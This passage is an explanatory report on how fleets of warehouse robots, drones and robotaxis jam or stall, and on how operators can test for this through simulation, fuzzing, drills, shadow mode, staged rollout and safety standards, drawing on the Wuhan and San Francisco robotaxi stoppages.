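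The San Francisco case also involved a failure, the power outage, but Waymo's cars were working and could still reach the remote staff. Smith had raised the possibility of the blackout also cutting off wireless service, which would have left the cars without any help.

### China's response

Apollo Go stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan on April 1. Later that month, the national government suspended new permits for driverless cars across the country and told cities to review their safety monitoring, according to Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The suspension went much further than California's response and was meant to stop companies from adding cars, starting tests or entering new cities.

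The industry kept growing during the pause on new permits. Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that Baidu's rival Pony.ai had 1,700 robotaxis by late May, about 250 more than two months earlier. The company presumably used permits it already had. The safety review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again in July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

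Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan by early August, as 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported. It initially avoided the busy center. On August 18, the service updated its terms, which now list network failures and lost communication among the risks that riders accept when they book. The new terms may protect Baidu against some complaints from passengers, but drivers stuck behind a stopped car have not agreed to them.

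A new national standard could do more. Its June draft required a driverless car's onboard system to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance. That would address the apparent cause of the Wuhan stoppage. It would also have applied to Waymo's queue if regulators counted a very late answer as failed assistance. The final version, GB 44721-2026, covers remote assistance and takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to TechNode.

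Since October 30, 2026, Shanghai has required companies in its driverless car test and demonstration programs to send staff to an immobilized car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Companies must also have one remote safety officer per car or, with special approval, at least one for every three cars.

The lower ratio would require at least 167 remote officers for the 500 cars in the earlier example. If each request takes half a minute, they could answer 334 a minute, so each car could ask for help every 90 seconds without a long queue forming. Giving the example's 40 answers a minute would take only 20 workers. Shanghai's ratio would therefore nearly rule out a queue like San Francisco's, but staffing would cost more than eight times as much.

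Remote officers can't help a car that has lost its connection, so in a failure like Wuhan's the 15-minute rule would matter more. A company can meet that rule for one stranded car with a single crew, but if 100 cars stop at once in different parts of the city, the company may need close to 100 crews unless the cars can get themselves off the road.

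## Testing fleet behavior before deployment

Robots that pass every test alone can still jam when they work as a fleet. A lone robot never waits behind another one, gives way or competes for a task, and most fleet failures start with such interactions. The number of pairs that can get in each other's way grows from one with two robots to 499,500 with 1,000. Operators therefore have to test the fleet as a whole, and starting in simulation and testing on the working floor last is the cheapest and safest order.

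Engineers can't easily derive these tests from one complete model of the fleet. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) explains that the whole system is too complex for a single model, its behavior varies too much to calculate in advance, and its makeup can change while it runs. The paper proposes many small scenarios instead. Each specifies what happens to the robots, how they should respond, or both, and software chooses the next test step during the run. A warehouse scenario might close an aisle for ten minutes, then require every robot to be moving again within two minutes of the aisle reopening.

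### Adding robots until the floor jams

The simplest fleet test is to add robots while keeping the floor the same. Luo and colleagues did this in a simulated warehouse of 33 by 36 squares, with 240 shelves and 22 workstations. They used a planner that Li, Tinka and colleagues developed with Amazon Robotics and described in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (2020). In this test, the planner replanned every 5 steps and prevented collisions over the next 10.

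| Robots | Tasks completed per step |
|---|---|
| 150 | About 5 |
| 175 | 5.4 (median) |
| 200 | Below 1 in eight of ten runs |
| 250 or more | Below 0.4 in every run |

Throughput was still rising at 175 robots, so there was little sign that adding 25 more would bring most runs nearly to a halt. An operator who plans to use 175 robots should test with many more, because a few slow robots or a closed aisle could have the same effect as a larger fleet.

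On the same floor, the simpler planner PIBT, which chooses moves one step at a time, kept throughput at about 4.4 from 250 to 400 robots. That is 19% below the other planner's peak, but many operators would accept the loss to avoid a sudden collapse. However, in a warehouse about twice as long and twice as wide, PIBT deadlocked with 1,200 or more robots.

An operator can estimate where throughput will stop rising before running a full density test. If ℓ is the share of tasks whose route crosses the busiest square, and c is the largest number of robots that can enter a square per step, then throughput λ must satisfy

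λ ≤ c/ℓ.

On the original floor, ℓ was 0.139 and c was 0.73, which gives a ceiling of about 5.3 tasks per step. The measured peak of 5.4 is slightly higher, so the ceiling is only approximate. Luo and colleagues estimated c from simulations on this map, so the close match is less impressive.

Testing at different robot densities can also expose a flawed objective. When Luo and colleagues rearranged the shelves solely to shorten trips, all 50 runs with 250 robots and all 50 with 300 collapsed. The shortest routes all led through the same crowded area. When the objective also penalized congestion, the median run with 300 robots completed 9.7 tasks per step.

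Even then, 1 of the 50 runs with 300 robots fell to 2.9 tasks per step. If each run has a 2% chance of such a failure, a test with ten runs will miss it 82% of the time. In *RoboVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 5,480 simulated navigation setups 20 times to separate systematic failures from chance events. Twenty repeats have a 64% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 5% of runs. But their runs averaged about a minute, which is far too short to reveal an order delayed for hours.

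The test also has to cover different patterns of demand. When workstations on the left received twice as many visits, even layouts designed for that demand collapsed at 300 robots. A density limit measured on an ordinary day may therefore be too high for a sale or a day when some stations are closed.

These tests reveal congestion and deadlock if they count the tasks each robot completes. Counting moves isn't enough, because robots can move in loops without making progress, although Zheng and colleagues rarely saw this. Li and colleagues assume that robots carry out every plan perfectly, so their grid tests miss failures that come from the robots' physical movement.

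### Giving the simulated robots weight and delays

A physical simulator adds acceleration, turning and delays. In *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?*, Varambally, Li and Koenig (2022) ran warehouse planners in the Gazebo simulator with 50 robots, 600 shelves and 8 stations. A robot needed 1.25 seconds to drive forward one square, about half a second to make a quarter turn and 2 seconds to attach to a shelf.

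Robots with such uneven timing soon fall out of step with a plan made for a grid. To prevent collisions, the software records the order in which robots should pass through each square. If robot A goes first, robot B can't enter until A has left, however late A is. With this method, timing errors make robots wait, so a less realistic plan usually reduces throughput.

The table shows results for one family of planners. Each figure is an average over three runs of 1,000 simulated seconds, converted to jobs per hour.

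| What the planner assumed | Collisions resolved 12 steps or seconds ahead | Collisions resolved for whole trips |
|---|---|---|
| Every move takes one step and turning takes no time | 875 | 835 |
| Each turn takes one step | 1,019 | 918 |
| Each action takes its measured time | 1,076 | 760 |

Using measured times raised throughput by 23% when plans were short, but the same realistic model did worst when plans covered the whole trip. Varambally and colleagues explain that frequent replanning corrects errors in a plan, and the whole-trip version replanned only about half as often. This effect could not have appeared in a grid simulator, where robots never depart from the plan.

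Newer testbeds can handle much larger fleets. *Advancing MAPF Toward the Real World* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SMART. According to *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (2025), SMART scales to thousands of robots and combines a physics simulator with software that enforces the order in which robots pass through each square. A separate program for each robot turns the plan into motion commands.

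SMART tests single batches of trips. Its successor, LSMART, keeps assigning new goals, as a warehouse does. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe LSMART in *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices*. They tested up to 2,000 robots. Each robot crosses a one-meter square in half a second at full speed but takes two seconds to make a quarter turn.

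In LSMART, short plans and frequent replanning gave the highest throughput with few robots, as in the 50-robot Gazebo study, but planning further ahead and replanning less often worked better with many robots. An operator who tuned the planner on a small pilot fleet could therefore choose the wrong setting for the full fleet.

The testbed also shows what happens when the planner runs out of time and the fleet needs a backup rule, such as following the unfinished plan with extra waits or switching to PIBT. Extra waits worked better on a map with scattered obstacles and many robots, while PIBT worked better where narrow doorways connected the rooms. Yan and colleagues record how often the fleet needs the backup rule, and an operator could track this frequency as an early sign of overload.

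Physical simulation reveals throughput lost to slow turns, late messages and planner failures. It won't reveal starvation if the simulator assigns goals at random, as LSMART does, because the real software that chooses orders never runs. LSMART's ten-minute runs are also too short for long waits to appear, and its simulated floors have no people.

### Searching automatically for failures

Engineers can list only the problems they think of, so another kind of test, called fuzzing, uses software to look for more. The software varies the test conditions, monitors what happens and uses the results to choose the next test.

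Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2022), in *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, built such a tester for groups of drones. It introduces an extra drone that disturbs the others without crashing into them. The test works as follows:

1. It places the extra drone at a random position and picks one of four behaviors: pushing a drone back, chasing one, flying between two, or herding the group.
2. It runs the mission. The mission fails if a drone in the group crashes or if the mission takes more than twice its normal time.
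3. If the mission succeeds, the software repeats the simulation with one object removed each time, including the extra drone, each obstacle and each member of the group. It measures how much each removal changes the other drones' positions.
4. It compares this pattern of influence with the patterns from earlier tests. If the pattern is new, the next test changes the conditions slightly. If it is familiar, the next test changes them a lot.
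5. It repeats these steps for 24 hours and saves every test that ends in failure.

If removing the extra drone shifts a group member by 3 meters, and removing either an obstacle or the leader shifts it by 1 meter, the extra drone accounts for 60% of the influence on that member. These percentages work better than tracking which parts of the program run, because a drone repeats nearly the same code however it flies.

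Jung and colleagues tested four research programs with groups of 4 to 15 drones. They found 42 distinct flaws with 15 root causes, and the developers confirmed all 42. Four of the causes show how varied they were:

| Flaw | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The leader had no code for avoiding its followers | It pushed a follower into a wall | Reuse the followers' avoidance code |
| The group measured progress by its average position | The leader flew on while one drone was stuck behind a wall | Make the leader wait for drones far behind |
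| The software could assign tasks to crashed drones | The group waited forever for a crashed drone to finish | Take tasks back from crashed drones |
| Drones chose detours without checking for obstacles | Two drones fled a corner and hit each other | Check the detour first |

The average position was a proxy for the group's progress. If three drones advance 10 meters and the fourth doesn't move, the average still advances 7.5 meters. Similarly, the average speed on the simulated highway didn't reveal that one car was parked.

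Fuzzing can also test the repairs. For one program, two repairs conflicted when the team applied all the repairs together, and the team had to adjust the repairs' settings. The combined repairs then removed all the flaws the team had found but added 11.4% overhead.

*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer testing method that searches for situations close to failure. It calculates how far the drones are from breaking five rules, including rules on distance, speed and progress toward the goal, then moves the extra drone to wherever the combined safety margin is smallest. In one program with four drones, 1,803 of 2,000 test missions failed with this method, compared with 1,521 with Jung and colleagues' method.

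The mix of failures changed with group size. In one program, collisions between group members made up 10% of failures with four drones, 34% with six, and 68% with eight. A test with four drones would have made obstacles look like the main danger. The share didn't rise steadily in another program, where it went from 76% to 56% to 68% as the group grew.

The newer tester found more crashes in the four-drone program but missed all three flaws that had made missions stall or run late in the older tester's runs. Zhou and colleagues explain that the rule about distance from obstacles dominated the combined score, so drones crashed before they could get stuck. A search for failures also needs an objective, and this one favored crashes over delays. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving progress more weight when looking for stalls. An operator could also run a separate search for each kind of failure.

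Failure rates from fuzzing don't predict how often a fleet will fail in service. In the four-drone program, 90% of missions failed under attack, but only 1 of 50 failed without one. Fuzzing results show that a failure is possible and how to reproduce it.

Other testers corrupt the data that vehicles rely on. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes one that shifts GPS positions by 5 or 10 meters. It succeeded in 28% to 100% of cases, depending on the control program and setup. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports that a single piece of false data could push robots off course or cause collisions. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) presents a tester for small drones that helps developers find the cause of a failure by identifying the smallest combination of conditions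 that triggers it.

A warehouse operator could replace the hostile drone with a blocked aisle, a slow robot or a sudden rush of orders. The older method removes one object at a time, so each test with 1,000 robots would need at least 1,000 extra simulations. Calculating a safety margin takes less computation. With either method, the search can find only failures that the simulator can produce and that fit the chosen definition of failure.

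### Giving every vehicle the same fault

Random faults in single vehicles are a poor test of shared systems. An operator also needs drills in which every vehicle loses its connection, receives the same wrong map or asks for help at the same time. In both the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages, many cars had the same problem.

A useful drill continues until the fleet has recovered. In the earlier example of 500 cars and 40 answers a minute, almost no cars wait when each asks for help once every 20 minutes of driving. Suppose the connection then fails, every car stops, and each needs one answer before it can restart.

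It might seem that the staff would need 12.5 minutes, or 500/40. But cars that restart soon begin sending new requests. If M cars are moving, that number changes by 40 − M/20 per minute, so after t minutes

M = 800(1 − e^(−t/20)).

M reaches 500 after about 20 minutes. Recovery therefore takes more than 50% longer than the simple estimate, even though the staff have plenty of capacity on a normal day.

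The operator should record where each vehicle stops, whether it blocks an exit or a traffic lane, and how long the last one takes to restart. The drill should also include the people and tools that would handle the emergency. If the help desk uses the same network as the cars, cutting the connection on a closed site would reveal that dependency, while a simulator might not.

Drills can reveal shared points of failure, unsafe stopping places and overloaded staff. They miss faults that nobody thought to include, and combinations such as a network failure during a flood. Operators can rehearse the most dangerous faults only in simulation or with empty vehicles, so the drills also provide little evidence of how passengers or other drivers would react.

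### Running the new planner without control

Once a new planner has passed these tests, it can run in shadow mode beside the old one. It receives the same live orders and robot positions and produces plans, but only the old planner's commands reach the robots.

Shadow mode tests the planner on real inputs without putting workers or customers at risk. It reveals problems such as missing positions, unusual orders and responses that take too long. Engineers can also use it to run automatic safety checks on every proposed move and ask dispatchers to review the decisions on which the planners disagree most.

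A test in which the old planner still directs the robots can't show whether the new planner would cause a jam. Suppose the new planner would send 30 robots through aisle A, but the old planner sends them through B. A minute later, the new planner plans from the robots' actual positions in B. Aisle A never fills up, so the jam never appears. Amazon's published tests of DeepFleet had a similar limit, because the old software was still directing the robots.

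Adding up the new planner's predicted savings could be misleading because each prediction starts from a floor that the old planner has kept in order. A better check is to copy the live positions and orders into a simulator at regular intervals, then let the new planner control the copy for an hour. This shows the consequences of its decisions, though only as accurately as the simulator represents the floor.

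### Releasing the planner in stages

The last test gives the new planner real control, first in a small area or on a quiet shift. This staged release can reveal problems that earlier tests leave out, such as worn wheels, poor wireless coverage and workers who find the new traffic confusing. It also limits the damage if something goes wrong.

A small first stage won't reveal problems that depend on density. A floor that jams with 200 robots may run perfectly for a month with 50. The operator should add robots in small steps near the planned maximum and run each stage through busy periods before treating it as complete.

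Dividing one floor between the old and new planners can also give a false result. Suppose each planner controls 100 robots, and each group would normally complete 1,000 tasks a day. If the new planner's robots push ahead at every crossing, they might complete 1,100 while the others complete 900. The new planner appears 22% better, but total throughput hasn't changed, and the advantage will disappear once all 200 robots use it.

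A fairer test gives each planner the whole floor on different days, in random order. The floor may need time to clear between planners, so that a jam or backlog from one doesn't affect the other's results. An operator with many similar warehouses could instead assign the planners to sites at random and compare the sites.

Short trials are weak evidence about rare failures. If n similar, independent days pass without a shutdown, the 95% upper limit on the daily shutdown rate is about 3/n. Thirty days without a shutdown are compatible with a rate of one every ten days, and it takes about 300 such days to rule out a rate above one every hundred days.

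The operator should decide in advance what will end the trial. A collision, an order that waits longer than an agreed limit, or a workload above an agreed maximum could each return control to the old planner. Staff need to practice the handover, because the old planner may struggle to take over a floor that is already jammed.

### Measuring waits, near misses and workloads

Those stopping rules work only if the tests record more than throughput. To measure the longest wait, the operator has to include unfinished orders. Suppose 990 orders take 5 minutes each and 10 others sit untouched for 8 hours. A report that covers only completed orders would list 5 minutes as both the average and the longest wait, and would miss the 8-hour delays.

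The age of the oldest open order exposes the problem:

A(t) = t − r,

where t is the current time and r is the time when the oldest unfinished order arrived. If A rises by one minute every minute for hours, the same order has been waiting throughout. The operator can check this in simulation, provided that the simulator uses the real assignment software and runs for at least a full shift of busy demand.

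Near misses give earlier warning of collisions. The simplest way to measure them is with Zhou and colleagues' distance rule, d − d_s, where d is the actual distance to an obstacle and d_s is the required safe distance. A negative value means a vehicle came too close, even if it didn't hit anything.

Distance alone can be a misleading measure of danger. A robot half a meter from a worker and approaching at 0.2 meters per second would reach the worker in 2.5 seconds, while one 2 meters away and approaching at 2 meters per second would take 1 second. Operators can record both distance and time to contact, then report near misses per 1,000 encounters, because a raw count could fall if fewer people entered the area, even if each visit became more dangerous.

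Measuring load per worker requires recording each person's picks, lifted weight and pauses between tasks, for the busiest hour and the whole shift. The heaviest individual load matters as well as the spread across workers. A simulator can predict how often robots will bring work to each station but not how people will feel after a shift, so testers should also ask workers about fatigue and pain in a staged trial.

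Some of these records could be used to discipline individuals. Workers may hide near misses or discomfort if they could be disciplined for reporting them, which would make the planner look safer than it is. An operator who wants accurate data would keep the test records separate from performance reviews.

### What safety standards require

Machine safety rules cover collisions with people in much more detail than they cover traffic among robots.

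| Rule | Main requirements | Does it cover the fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 20, 2027 | Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed area or detect people and obstacles | Mainly the single machine |
| ISO 3691-4, an international standard for driverless industrial trucks | Braking, detection of people and safe operating zones | The truck and its control system, which may be partly outside the truck |
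| R15.08, a US standard for industrial mobile robots | Part 1 covers the robot's design, and Part 2 covers its installation at a site | Part 2 includes fleets |
| UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe | Mainly the vehicle and the systems it depends on |

The EU regulation also provides for a human supervisor who can remotely stop or start an autonomous machine or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine is working, directly or through a camera. A supervisor can manage this for one stopped robot but would become a bottleneck if they had to check 100 locations.

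The regulation's definition of machinery includes groups of machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A warehouse fleet with one planner might fit that definition, in which case the manufacturer would have to assess risks from combining the machines. But the specific rules for autonomous machines cover what each machine must do around people and obstacles, and include no test for congestion or deadlock.

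ISO 3691-4 and Part 2 of R15.08 come closer to real warehouse conditions because they cover the site as well as the robot. An installer has to consider where people walk, where robots have too little clearance and how the zones are marked. A fleet could meet these requirements and still leave distant orders waiting indefinitely or give one worker most of the heavy lifting, since neither problem necessarily causes a robot to hit someone.

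UL 4600 is the most flexible of the four because it doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests. The company states its safety claims and supports them with reasoning and evidence. It could claim, for example, that no single network fault will leave more than 20 cars in traffic lanes for over ten minutes, and support that claim with simulations and drills. If the company makes claims only about how safely each car drives, its safety case may barely cover the risk of 500 cars stopping together.
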